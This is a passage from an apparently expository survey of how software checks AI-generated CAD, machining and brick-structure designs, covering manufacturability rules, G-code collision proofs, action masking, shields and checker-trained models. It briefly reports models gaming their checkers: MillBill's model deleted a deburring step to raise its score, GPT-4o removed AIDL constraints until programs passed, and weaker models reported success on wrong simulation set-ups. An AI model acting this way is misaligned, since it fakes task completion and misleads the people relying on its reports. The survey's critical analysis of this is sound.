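| Walls taper slightly ("draft") | Moulding, casting | The part has to slide out of the mould |
| No undercuts | Moulding, casting | An overhang locks the part in the mould |
| Walls even and not too thick | Moulding | Thick areas cool slowly, which causes dents and warping |
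| Walls not too thin | Milling | Thin walls bend and vibrate under the cutter |
| Rounded inner corners | Milling | A rotating cutter cannot make a sharp one |
| Surfaces within reach of the tool | Milling | The tool's holder would hit the part |

Software can test all of these by measuring the CAD model, but it needs a separate test for each. *CAST* (2026), a study of castable designs, notes that a shape can be free of undercuts and still break the rules for draft or wall thickness. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for CAD programs, tests that walls are at least 1.0 mm thick and that holes are not too narrow or too deep. Its documentation states that it does not test tool access, undercuts, draft or tolerances.

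Some rules describe good practice rather than a physical limit. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026), which trains a model to predict whether a workshop can make a part, follows one milled part through several corrections. The last correction concerns a hole 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep, which a machinist can drill but which is not recommended. A checker that enforces the recommendation will reject some parts that a workshop could make.

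*AgentsCAD* (2026) modifies parts for 3D printing, then checks the result with GPT-4o instead of a deterministic checker. It gives the model pictures of the modified part and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether certain edges look rounded. This can catch a modification that failed without raising an error, but the verdict again depends on a language model's judgement.

Even wall thickness can be hard to check, because there is more than one way to measure it. *Process-Aware Thickness Analysis in CAD Models using Hybrid Geometric Methods* (Baltadouros and Duflou, 2026) compares two. The ray method measures the distance through the material to the opposite side, along a line perpendicular to the surface. The sphere method finds the largest sphere that fits inside the part and touches the surface at the point being measured. The ray method can overestimate thickness where the two surfaces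 aren't parallel, and the sphere method underestimates it near outer edges and corners.

Baltadouros and Duflou use spheres to find walls that are too thick for moulding and rays to find walls that are too thin for milling. A ray can overestimate a wall's thickness and so hide a thin spot, although they argue that overestimates do no harm because the milling rule looks only for thin spots. If the two faces of a wall lean towards each other at 30 degrees, the ray is about 15% longer than the shortest distance across, so a wall 0.9 mm thick measures 1.04 mm and passes a 1.0 mm limit. Rays therefore make the checker unsound for this rule. Spheres would make it incomplete, because they would reject some good corners, but those false alarms are preferable where a thin wall would be dangerous.

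Their milling check also measures height against thickness, because a tall rib can pass the thickness rule and still vibrate under the cutter.

Tool access takes a little more calculation. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses the machining operations and conventional software works out the tool's path. A milling cutter sits in a holder much wider than itself, so the software tests each point it has to reach with the rule

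highest part surface within distance ρ − height of the point ≤ usable length of the cutter,

where ρ is how far the holder sticks out beyond the side of the cutter. With the paper's 40 mm holder and a 10 mm cutter, ρ is 15 mm. If 50 mm of the cutter is usable, it can't reach the floor of a 60 mm deep pocket within 15 mm of the wall. The rule tests only the area around the point and not around every position the tool passes through, so it can still accept places where the holder would collide.

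### Simulating the cut

These rules apply to the finished shape. Software can check the machining steps by starting with a digital block, removing everything the cutter passes through and comparing the remainder with the design.

*CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such a simulation to build a dataset of about 50,000 synthetic machining sequences, then trained a planner on it. The simulation divides the block into a grid with 4 mm spacing and measures two errors. Overcut is the material wrongly removed, as a share of the part's volume. Residual is the material wrongly left in place, as a share of all the material that had to be removed. Overcut is worse because no later step can put the material back.

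| Test set | Overcut | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic parts | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 800 records of real machining | 1.3% | 18.5% |

One of their experiments shows why checking the order of operations isn't enough. In it, the part of the planner that draws toolpaths was given no information about the material already removed. The share of operation sequences the planner got exactly right hardly changed, from 82.9% to 82.6%, but its score for removing the right material fell from 0.90 to 0.31 out of 1. A plan validator that saw only the names and order of the operations would have missed almost all of this drop.

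The coarse grid limits what the simulation can detect. An 8 mm hole is two cells wide, so a hole 1 mm too wide may look correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish machining accuracy. They used the simulation to filter the dataset, score the results and train a second model, which gave the planner feedback during its training. But the planner's output for a new part doesn't have to pass the simulation.

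*MillBill* uses the simulation in a repair loop. The software tests 600,000 points on the part's surface against a tolerance of 0.1 mm and reports each faulty region to the language model, along with the operation that last cut there. On 100 parts, an average of 95.6% of the surface was within tolerance after one attempt and 97.4% after up to three. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own toolpath code and got no feedback, reached 94.3%. However, MillBill's software reached 97.0% from a standard plan without a language model, so its language model contributed very little of the accuracy.

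On one part, the first attempt cut too deep over 7.5% of the surface. The language model then deleted the deburring step, and the second attempt brought 99.9% of the surface within tolerance. Deburring removes the small ridges of metal that a cutter leaves along edges. The simulation doesn't include these ridges, so deleting the step could only improve the score, but in a workshop somebody would still have to remove them.

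Neither system accounts for bending of the tool or for collisions with the clamps that hold the part.

### Proving that a path is free of collisions

A simulation can include clamps, but in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, Lee (2026) aims to prove that the tool will not hit them. The proof applies to G-code, the text commands that drive a machine tool. G00 moves the tool quickly through air, and G01 moves it in a straight line while it cuts.

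The software divides the workspace into small cubes called voxels and labels each one as tool, stock (the raw material), environment (clamps and other fixtures) or empty. It converts each command into the set of voxels the tool passes through. During a G00 move, the machine's axes may not move in step, so the exact route is uncertain and the software uses the whole box between the start and end points.

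The software also pads the tool on every side with a user-chosen number of extra voxels, to allow for deviations such as a bending tool or a lagging motor. The padding must also cover rounding errors, because the software rounds every coordinate down to a whole voxel.

Separation logic comes from computer science, where it helps to prove that programs sharing a computer's memory don't interfere with one another. Its central operator joins two statements about memory, and the combined statement is true only if the two concern separate memory cells. Lee treats voxels as the memory cells. The disjointness proof joins "the tool occupies these voxels" and "the environment occupies those", and the combined statement is true only if the two sets have no voxel in common. The path of a G00 move must be empty, while a G01 move may also pass through stock, which the software then relabels as empty.

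Lee works through a one-dimensional example. Positions run from 0 to 10, with stock at 4, 5 and 6, a clamp at 8 and 9, and the tool at 0. For simplicity, there is no padding.

1. **G00 to 3.** The path crosses only empty positions, so the software accepts it.
2. **G01 to 6.** The path crosses stock, which is allowed, and the software relabels 4, 5 and 6.
3. **G00 to 9.** The path covers 6, 7, 8 and 9. It shares 8 and 9 with the clamp, so the proof fails before the machine moves.

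A companion paper, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026), proposes having a language model write the G-code. Whenever the proof fails, the model would receive a "conflict box", the smallest box that contains all the shared voxels. In the paper's sample message, the collision is at line N045, and the box runs from 45 to 55 in X and Y and from −10 to 0 in Z. The message tells the model to avoid the box and suggests lifting the tool before moving it sideways. Like the percentages in the structural prompt, the box gives the model the location and size of the error.

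The published rules, however, contain a serious error. The software uses the padded path both to check for obstacles and to mark stock as removed. Suppose the padding in the one-dimensional example is one voxel and the tool cuts from 2 to 5, removing the stock at 4 and 5. The padded path extends to 6, so the software marks 6 as empty too, although the material is still there. The proof would then accept a G00 move to 6, and the tool would hit solid stock at full speed. A simple correction is to use the padded tool to check for obstacles and the real tool to remove stock.

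Most of this is still a proposal. Lee used a test part from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to demonstrate a program that reads surfaces from a CAD file, and worked through the collision examples on paper. Neither paper reports a trial with a language model or on a machine, and Lee writes that experimental validation is still under way. The program outputs a cylinder's centre and radius but not whether the cylinder is a solid post or a hole, information the prover would need.

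The proof also relies on someone entering every clamp. The software treats any voxel not assigned to an object as empty, so if the operator forgets a clamp, the prover accepts a path through it.

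## The view that the planner should be unable to propose a forbidden step

In a repair loop, a planner may write forty steps before a checker reports that the second was impossible. If software can recognise an impossible step in advance, it can remove that step from the planner's options, so the planner never writes the faulty plan. Computer scientists call programs produced with this kind of guarantee "correct by construction". In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with verification, which tests an existing program. Removing forbidden steps in advance is most attractive where a wrong step does lasting damage, as in machining, or where forbidden steps greatly outnumber permitted ones.

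### Masking invalid actions

A reinforcement-learning policy gives every action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An action mask changes the scores of invalid actions before this conversion. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all score 1.0, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to 33% each.

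The mask also affects learning. If the policy takes the first of four actions and earns a reward of 1, training without a mask changes the actions' scores in the proportions +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the score of the third action, which is invalid, does not change. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct update for the masked policy, so the usual training methods still work.

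The common alternative is to leave every action available and penalise invalid ones. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. A randomly chosen unit is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map, but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. The masked policy solved the task on every map, with a score of 40. The penalised policy, with the best of four penalty sizes, also scored 40 on the smallest map, but never averaged more than 1 on the larger maps.

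One reason may be that penalties for invalid actions also discourage valid ones. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), a neural network uses the same internal features in many situations, so training against an action where it is invalid also lowers its probability in unvisited situations where it is valid. For example, a machining policy penalised for drilling loose plates might rarely choose to drill clamped ones.

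However, a mask doesn't teach the policy the rule. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the score fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. On the largest map, the policy chose an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. An engineer who trains a planner with a mask therefore has to keep the mask running afterwards, and can't rely on the planner to avoid forbidden steps that the mask fails to block.

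### Shields that look ahead

A simple mask tests only whether the next step is possible, but some possible steps are harmless in themselves and still make an accident unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a rule that only forbids driving over the edge would act too late.

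Their solution is a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. It can either give the planner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the planner's chosen action if it is unsafe. To build the shield, software treats the task as a game in which the environment and the system take turns, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The software finds the states from which the system can avoid losing no matter what the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system within those states.

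The calculation needs a simplified, conservative model of the environment. As in LLM-Modulo, the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the planner is.

A shield can enforce only what Alshiekh and colleagues call a safety specification, a rule whose every violation becomes irreparable at some definite moment. "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" qualifies, because closing the valve after two seconds permanently breaks the rule. "The machine eventually drills the hole" doesn't qualify, because a machine that hasn't drilled yet still could. A shield can therefore prevent a collision but can't make the planner finish the part. If a planner mills away the last surface that a clamp could grip, the shield may forbid all further cutting.

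### Restricting what a language model can write

A language model writes in tokens, or short pieces of text, and picks each one from a list of probabilities much as a policy picks an action. Restricted decoding applies a mask to this list. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses it in BrickGPT, a language model that designs toy-brick structures. A line such as "2x4 (3,5,0)" describes one brick, so the software lets the model start a line only with a digit and follow it only with an "x".

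This had almost no effect on BrickGPT, which had learned the format in training, but it helped the untrained models in the comparison. The guarantee is also weak, because "3x5 (3,5,0)" follows the format even though the set contains no 3 × 5 brick.

A design language can rule out more serious errors. *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIDL, a language for two-dimensional drawings. The model describes how shapes relate to one another, and a constraint solver calculates the exact coordinates. To draw a telephone handset, the model places a rectangle, some lines and some arcs in rough positions, then adds constraints, such as that an arc ends at a corner of the rectangle or that two arcs have the same diameter. The solver adjusts the shapes until all the constraints hold.

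Shapes that the program joins therefore stay joined when someone edits the drawing. When Jones and colleagues asked a language model to raise the light of a lighthouse, the whole lighthouse grew taller in AIDL. In OpenSCAD, an established CAD language without such constraints, the light moved up and separated from the tower.

The constraints also made programs harder to write. Jones and colleagues ran 36 prompts ten times each with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and allowed up to five attempts per run. The model produced a valid program in 64% of runs with AIDL, 79% with OpenSCAD, and 94% with a version of AIDL that had no constraints.

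The model's response to errors is more worrying, because it usually deleted constraints or parts of the drawing until the software accepted the program. The solver enforces every constraint in the program, but the model writes the program and can pass by leaving constraints out. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a firm that relied on this method should still keep its essential constraints in a file that the model can't edit.

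### DeciCAD's vocabulary of actions

*DeciCAD* applies a similar idea to three-dimensional modelling. The agent issues actions such as Extrude(sketch=S3, distance=10mm) instead of writing a program, and each argument must be the right type. An extrusion needs a sketch, a choice between adding and cutting material, a direction, and either a distance or an instruction to extend all the way through.

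The software looks up sketch S3 in the live CAD document, performs the operation and checks the result, including the number of solids and the volume. If S3 doesn't exist, the document stays unchanged and the agent receives an error message identifying the problem. DeciCAD is therefore partly a restriction on actions and partly a repair loop. The restriction doesn't prevent poorly chosen dimensions, so DeciCAD would accept the misplaced hole in the earlier mounting plate because 3 mm is a valid distance.

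A vocabulary can also be too small. DeciCAD calls a vocabulary "action-sufficient" if, in every state the task can reach, some available action is as good as the best operation the CAD software offers. Without an action for rounding edges, no agent could finish the mounting plate, however capable its model or long its training.

In tests on four benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 used either DeciCAD or Claude Code, where it wrote ordinary CAD programs. It scored higher for surface accuracy with DeciCAD on all four, but only by 0.2 to 3.4 points out of 100. DeciCAD more clearly reduced the amount of text the model wrote, by 45–88%.

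A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, benefited more. Before any CAD training, it produced measurable geometry on 12.5% of tasks by writing code and on 61.5% with DeciCAD. After two stages of training, the figures were 65.5% and 73.5%. A narrow vocabulary seems to make up for a lack of skill, so it helps less as the model improves.

### How BrickGPT builds a structure

BrickGPT combines several of these techniques and shows how much each one achieves. Pun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, on more than 47,000 stable brick structures with written descriptions. The structures stand on a baseplate in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. They use eight types of brick, from 1 × 1 to 2 × 6, all one unit tall.

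Given a description such as "a bench with a vertical back support", the model writes one brick per line, from the bottom layer to the top. Each prediction depends on the description and all the bricks so far. The software then applies three local checks:

- The brick must belong to the library of eight types.
- It must lie inside the grid.
- It must not occupy a cell that another brick already fills. (Lee's G-code proofs apply the same kind of test to tools and clamps.)

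If a brick fails, the software discards it and the model tries again. Each time the model repeats a rejected brick, the software makes the model's choices slightly more random to discourage further repeats.

When the model has finished the structure, the software calculates whether it would stand. A brick can experience its own weight, pressure from above, support from below, sideways forces from its neighbours, and friction at the studs that hold bricks together. For a brick at rest, the forces must cancel out, and so must their turning effects:

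ΣF = 0 and Σ(L × F) = 0,

where F is a force and L its lever arm. An optimisation program searches for forces that satisfy these equations for all the bricks together, with as little friction as possible. Wherever two bricks touch, the forces between them must be equal and opposite.

Each brick then gets a stability score:

s = (F_T − D) / F_T,

where D is the largest friction force the brick needs at any connection, and F_T is the most a connection can bear, which Pun and colleagues set at 0.98 N (roughly the weight of 100 g). A brick that needs 0.49 N scores 0.5. A brick that needs more than 0.98 N, or that can't balance at all, scores 0, and a single zero means that the structure fails.

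The software then rolls the design back to the point before the first unstable brick. Suppose a structure has 60 bricks, and bricks 25, 40 and 41 score 0. The software keeps the first 24 and recalculates their scores, because some of them may have depended on the removed bricks. Once the remaining structure is stable, the model continues building. The software allows up to 100 rollbacks.

Pun and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on 250 descriptions:

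| Version | Valid structures | Stable structures |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| With local checks | 100% | 24.0% |
| With local checks and rollback | 100% | 98.8% |

The local checks eliminated every collision, but 190 of the 250 structures would still have collapsed. Rollback reduced that number to three, leaving 98.8% stable. The structures matched their descriptions about equally well in all three versions. Like the structural framework's compliance rate, the 98.8% comes from the same checker that drives the loop, although people and robots did build some of the designs.

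### Why a mask can't guarantee stability

The two kinds of check differ because a collision violates a safety specification, meaning that no later step can repair it. Adding more bricks never separates two that overlap, so the software can reject a colliding brick at once without losing any good design. Instability in a half-built structure, however, is often temporary.

BrickGPT works from the bottom up, so in a model of a swing it places the seat before the beam from which the seat hangs. At that point the seat is unsupported and scores 0 for stability. A mask that required stability after every brick would block the seat, so BrickGPT could never build a swing. A stable partial structure can also become unstable later, when a brick near the top overloads a connection near the bottom.

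Pun and colleagues give this as their main reason for waiting until the structure is complete. They also mention time, because one stability calculation takes about 0.35 seconds for a typical structure, which adds up if the software repeats it for every brick.

A shield could in principle work out which half-built structures still have a stable completion, but no computer can check every combination of placements for a structure of 60 bricks. With eight brick types, most of which can face two ways, and 8,000 cells, a single brick has roughly 100,000 possible placements.

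Other engineering rules divide in the same way. Software can enforce a minimum distance between a bolt hole and the edge of a plate as soon as the planner places the hole, provided no later step adds material there. It can't judge the sway of a steel frame from one beam, because the remaining beams and columns may stiffen the frame.

A stable result doesn't guarantee a buildable sequence either. Someone following BrickGPT's order would have to hold the swing's seat in the air until the beam was in place. For assembly by robots, Pun and colleagues used a separate program to reorder the bricks so that every intermediate structure stands by itself and withstands the robots' handling. That program masks unstable steps, but the design is already complete by then, so the mask restricts only the order of assembly.

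### What BrickAnything changed

*BrickAnything* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a three-dimensional shape instead of a description. BrickGPT gives grid coordinates for every brick, but BrickAnything gives them only for the first. It describes each later brick by its size and by where it attaches, above or below, to an earlier brick, called its parent.

The model therefore can't propose a floating brick. The new order also works for the swing, because the model can build a post, then the beam, and then hang the seat from the beam.

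The software still rejects bricks that collide or don't fit their parent, and calculates stability at the end. If the structure is unstable, the software rolls back to the point before the parent of the first unstable brick, in case the parent is the real cause. Ni and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of better and worse structures.

They tested it on 500 difficult shapes for which Legolization, an established search program, had found no stable structure:

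| Version | Valid | Stable | Average rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent encoding, no checks | 68.6% | 60.6% | none |
| With local checks | 100% | 72.0% | none |
| With local checks and rollback | 100% | 82.4% | 0.44 |
| Complete system, with training on pairs | 100% | 83.4% | 0.42 |
| Complete system, but with BrickGPT's encoding | 100% | 76.0% | 6.75 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the encoding and the rollback method suited to it. The parent encoding made more structures stable and needed about one-sixteenth as many rollbacks. On 500 easier shapes, both versions reached 100%, averaging 0.18 and 3.62 rollbacks. These averages count only structures that ended up stable, so they leave out the worst cases.

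A better design language can prevent many errors that a local mask misses, but the final calculation was still needed. About one in six difficult shapes still had no stable result, though some of them may be impossible to build stably with these eight bricks.

### Dead ends, delays and lost designs

A planner restricted to permitted steps can still reach a point from which no good design is possible. In BrickGPT's test, three structures were still unstable after all 100 rollbacks. Defenders of this view answer that software can look ahead, as a shield does, or go back, as BrickGPT does. Going back is easy when the software only has to delete a brick on a screen, but in machining it is possible only in simulation.

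The restrictions can also slow the planner down. BrickGPT, which was trained for the task, needed a median of two rollbacks and 40.8 seconds per structure. Pun and colleagues didn't apply rejection and rollback to the untrained LLaMA model, because so many of its bricks failed that generation time rose sharply. Restrictions are therefore a poor substitute for a competent planner. When the planner is competent, they add little time or even save some, as the reduced output in DeciCAD suggests.

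The most serious drawback is the loss of good designs. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that a shield interferes as little as possible and forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. But which actions count as dangerous depends on a cautious model of the environment, and the shield forbids more when that model is cruder. AIDL doesn't let a program refer to edges that appear when one shape cuts into another. Jones and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that every shape remains possible, though some take more work to describe.

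*DeciCAD* provides the best evidence on whether missing operations do harm. They should do the most harm on difficult tasks, but on the hardest seventh of each benchmark the agent scored higher with DeciCAD than with Claude Code. This result is reassuring for designs like those in the benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about unusual ones.

Lost designs are also hard to notice. When a mask removes an option, the planner never proposes it, so there is no report to read. If an independent checker rejects a proposal instead, an engineer can read the report and may realise that the rule is too strict. A shield that acts after the planner's choice also avoids the problem, because the software can record every action it replaces. This seems better for rules that express good practice, such as a recommended maximum depth for a narrow hole, rather than physical limits.

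## The view that the checks should be trained into the planner

A mask keeps a planner from taking forbidden steps but doesn't train it to avoid them, so Huang and Ontañón's policy did much worse once they removed the mask. The alternative is to let the planner make mistakes during training, have the checker grade them, and adjust the planner until it makes fewer. After training, the planner writes each design in one go, and the checker has little or nothing left to do.

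The main attraction is speed, because a trained planner needs simulations only during training, while a repair loop may need ten for every new design. A repair loop also leaves the planner unchanged, so the planner can make the same mistake on the next job.

Several CAD systems already learn from automatic grading, but the grading is often narrow. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), which turns engineering drawings into CAD programs, runs each program and rewards the model for how closely the resulting solid overlaps the intended one. A part can score well on overlap and still be too weak. *PhyCAD*, the four-grade system mentioned earlier, adds finite element analysis to the grading.

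### How PhyCAD sets its tasks

PhyCAD's developers start from about 110,000 existing CAD programs. For each part, their software fixes one end, pulls on the other with 100 kN (about the weight of ten tonnes) and calculates the stress, the largest displacement and the mass, assuming the part is made of structural steel. It then removes the dimensions from the part's description and asks the model to design the lightest possible part of the same general form.

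The limits on stress, displacement and mass are each 10% above the original part's values, rounded up. Every task therefore has at least one solution, and a design can't pass simply by being heavy. The prompt gives the overall size only as a range, such as 0.25 to 0.5 m along one axis.

The model first learned by imitation from 11,024 example programs. It then practised on 62,670 further tasks without examples, making four attempts at each, and the checker sorted the attempts into levels:

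| Level | Result | Comparison with other attempts at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No valid solid | How far the program got |
| 1 | Valid solid, wrong size or missing features | Closeness to the size range, share of features present |
| 2 | Correct geometry, but the analysis fails or a physical limit is exceeded | Closeness to the three limits |
| 3 | Passes everything | Low mass, and some margin on stress and displacement |

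### Why a higher level always wins

The training signal for attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = λ_L (Lᵢ − L̄) + λ_w Rᵢ.

Lᵢ is the attempt's level, and L̄ is the average level of the four attempts. Rᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1, is the attempt's rank among attempts at the same level. The weights λ_L and λ_w set how much the level and the rank count.

PhyCAD's developers wanted no advantage within a level to outweigh a higher level. If attempt *i* is at a higher level than attempt *j*, the average cancels and the difference between their signals is

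Aᵢ − Aⱼ = λ_L (Lᵢ − Lⱼ) + λ_w (Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

The levels differ by at least 1. In the worst case, the attempt at the higher level ranks last there (−1) and the attempt at the lower level ranks first (+1), so the ranks contribute −2λ_w. The difference is at least λ_L − 2λ_w, which is positive whenever λ_L > 2λ_w. PhyCAD uses λ_L = 1.0 and λ_w = 0.25, which guarantees a gap of at least 0.5.

Suppose four attempts reach levels 1, 2, 2 and 3, and one of the two at level 2 is better than the other on every measure. The average level is 2, so the attempts at levels 1 and 3 get signals of −1 and +1. The better attempt at level 2 gets +0.25, and the other gets −0.25. Training makes the choices behind attempts with positive signals more likely and the choices behind attempts with negative signals less likely.

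A simpler reward would add up all the scores, but then a very light part that bends too far could score higher than a part that meets every limit. When PhyCAD's developers tried a reward without levels on another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the share of designs that passed every check fell from 21.8% to 18.8%, even though more programs produced valid solids. With the levels, that share rose to 39.5%.

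At level 3, PhyCAD gives no extra reward for margins above 10%. If the stress limit is 200 MPa, a part at 180 MPa gets the same reward for its stress margin as a part at 120 MPa. This cap keeps the model from adding steel for larger margins, since mass still counts. But it also teaches the model to design close to the limits, which is only safe if the checker's errors are smaller than the remaining margin.

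### Results on 3,373 tasks

PhyCAD's developers kept 3,373 tasks out of training for the final test. They also gave the same tasks to much larger commercial models, with a single prompt and no simulator.

| Model | Valid solid | Size within range | All physical limits met | Everything met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 73.8% | 42.3% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 62.4% | 35.6% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
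| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 18.6% | 11.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation | 94.3% | 77.7% | 39.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 91.3% | 57.4% | 55.7% |

This result is impressive for Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Reinforcement learning also raised the joint success of the study's other four small models, the best of which reached 58.1%.

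The comparison with the large models is less informative. Claude Opus 5's designs met the displacement limit on 46.5% of tasks and the stress limit on 49.9%, but met all three limits, including mass, on only 8.4%, which suggests that many of its parts were strong enough but too heavy. The small model had been trained on tens of thousands of parts from the same collection, with limits set in the same way, which taught it roughly how heavy such a part should be. The large models had to estimate this without such training, and neither is its maker's newest model.

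The remaining 44.3%, about 1,494 of the 3,373 designs, matter more for anyone who would drop the final check. All but about 29 of them are valid solids that would open normally in CAD software, and nothing in the planner's output distinguishes them from the good designs. The guarantee about levels doesn't help either, because it covers only the order of the training signals, not what the model produces afterwards.

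PhyCAD doesn't run simulations while it designs, though its checker could easily test each finished design once. Other systems do run simulations as they design. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, do this for assemblies of several parts. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, by changing about 1,650 values in its CAD model. It was allowed fifteen simulations and lowered the measure of strain by a third, at a cost of $19 in language-model use. A person still had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success.

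*IterCAD* (2026) takes a middle position by training the model to inspect its current result and decide whether to revise it or stop. The model therefore learns to repair designs as well as write them.

### Bricks without rollback

BrickGPT reaches 98.8% stability by removing bricks and trying again. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, ask whether a model can learn stability well enough to make these retries unnecessary. Their system, STABLE, takes a list of points describing a three-dimensional shape and generates the whole brick structure in one pass.

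During training, it gets a reward with four parts:

- **Collisions:** minus 2 for each grid cell that more than one brick fills, down to −10.
- **Shape:** up to 5 for matching the target.
- **Interlocking:** up to 3, according to the share of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two bricks below.
- **Connection:** up to 2, according to the share of filled cells that belong to the main structure standing on the ground.

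A structure gets the last two only if it has no collisions and stays inside the grid. This favours valid structures but, unlike PhyCAD's levels, doesn't guarantee that they score higher than invalid ones. For example, a structure with one colliding cell and a perfect shape scores 3, the same as a connected structure without collisions that matches a fifth of the shape and has no interlocking.

| Version | Free of collisions | Shape match (0 to 1) | Average stability | Stability of weakest brick | Time per structure |
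|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT with rollback | 100% | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 895 s |
| STABLE after imitation | 0% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 184 s |
| STABLE after reinforcement learning | 99% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58 s |

The middle row is the strongest evidence for using the checker to train the model. After imitating more than 42,000 stable structures, the model could reproduce shapes, but every structure it built contained a collision. It learned to avoid collisions only through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning alone also failed, because without the imitation stage the model never wrote a usable structure that the software could reward.

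The speed comparison is weaker. BrickGPT with rollback took an average of 895 seconds in this test, but Pun and colleagues measured a median of 40.8 seconds. They trained BrickGPT on written descriptions, and it seems poorly suited to the new task. Without its checks, only 10% of its structures in this test were free of collisions, compared with 37% that were valid in its original test, so it probably needed far more rollbacks. STABLE may well be faster on a fair test, but I doubt it would be fifteen times faster.

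Only 49% of STABLE's structures were fully connected, despite the perfect stability scores, although on average 97% of the filled cells belonged to the main structure. A loose piece can be stable if it stands on the baseplate, but not if it floats. The stability averages count only structures that passed as valid, which may exclude some of the floating pieces. A structure in two pieces is a failure for someone who wants a single object to pick up, whatever its stability score.

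A check for collisions or loose pieces takes almost no time and would catch the remaining 1% of collisions, so there is little reason to omit it even when the full stability calculation is too slow.

### Teaching with a plan validator

Plan validators can also be used to train models. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the state before each action, the action itself and the state after it. They checked every transition with the validator VAL and used its reports for further training. In the final test, VAL scored the plans but gave the models no feedback.

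Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, improved from 28% to 94% valid plans in Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% in a logistics domain, and from 1% to 64% in the version of Blocksworld with misleading names. Reports that identified the failed precondition worked better than a bare "invalid", especially with the misleading names, where 64% of plans were valid compared with 49%.

Verma and colleagues would keep the validator. They point out that their models fall short of 100%, and propose using them inside LLM-Modulo, where a better planner would need fewer rounds of feedback.

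### Frontier models against classical planners

The strongest argument for relying less on outside help comes from general-purpose models not trained for a particular planning domain. Corrêa and two colleagues tested such models in the 2026 version of their study, using 360 new problems from eight PDDL domains. Some problems were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

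| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (older conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer among the newest models, had its best results in domains with repetitive patterns, and solved all 45 problems in one where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts. In the Rovers domain, which involves coordinating several vehicles, it solved 16 while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power and energy.

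For the second column, the researchers replaced every name with a random string. The rules stayed the same, so the conventional planners were unaffected, but every language model that had solved any problems before now solved fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Memory may explain some of its success, because in four domains it often recognised the puzzle from its structure alone. But it also did nearly as well as before in the four domains where it never recognised the puzzle.

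Engineering companies often use internal codes for parts and operations, so a planner that has learned what "drill" and "ream" usually involve may do worse with "OP-17" and "OP-22".

The planners also fail in different ways, which the totals don't show. A conventional planner searches using the rules, so when it can't solve a problem, it returns no plan. A language model may return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. Without VAL, a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro would get 245 valid plans and up to 115 invalid ones, with no labels to distinguish them. The study's count of valid plans depended on having a sound checker to reject the rest.

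### When a symbolic pipeline still helps

If models can plan this well alone, the software around them may no longer be worth the effort. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. In their pipeline, a language model translates a written request into PDDL, other language-model agents correct the translation using error reports, and a conventional planner then finds the plan.

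| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
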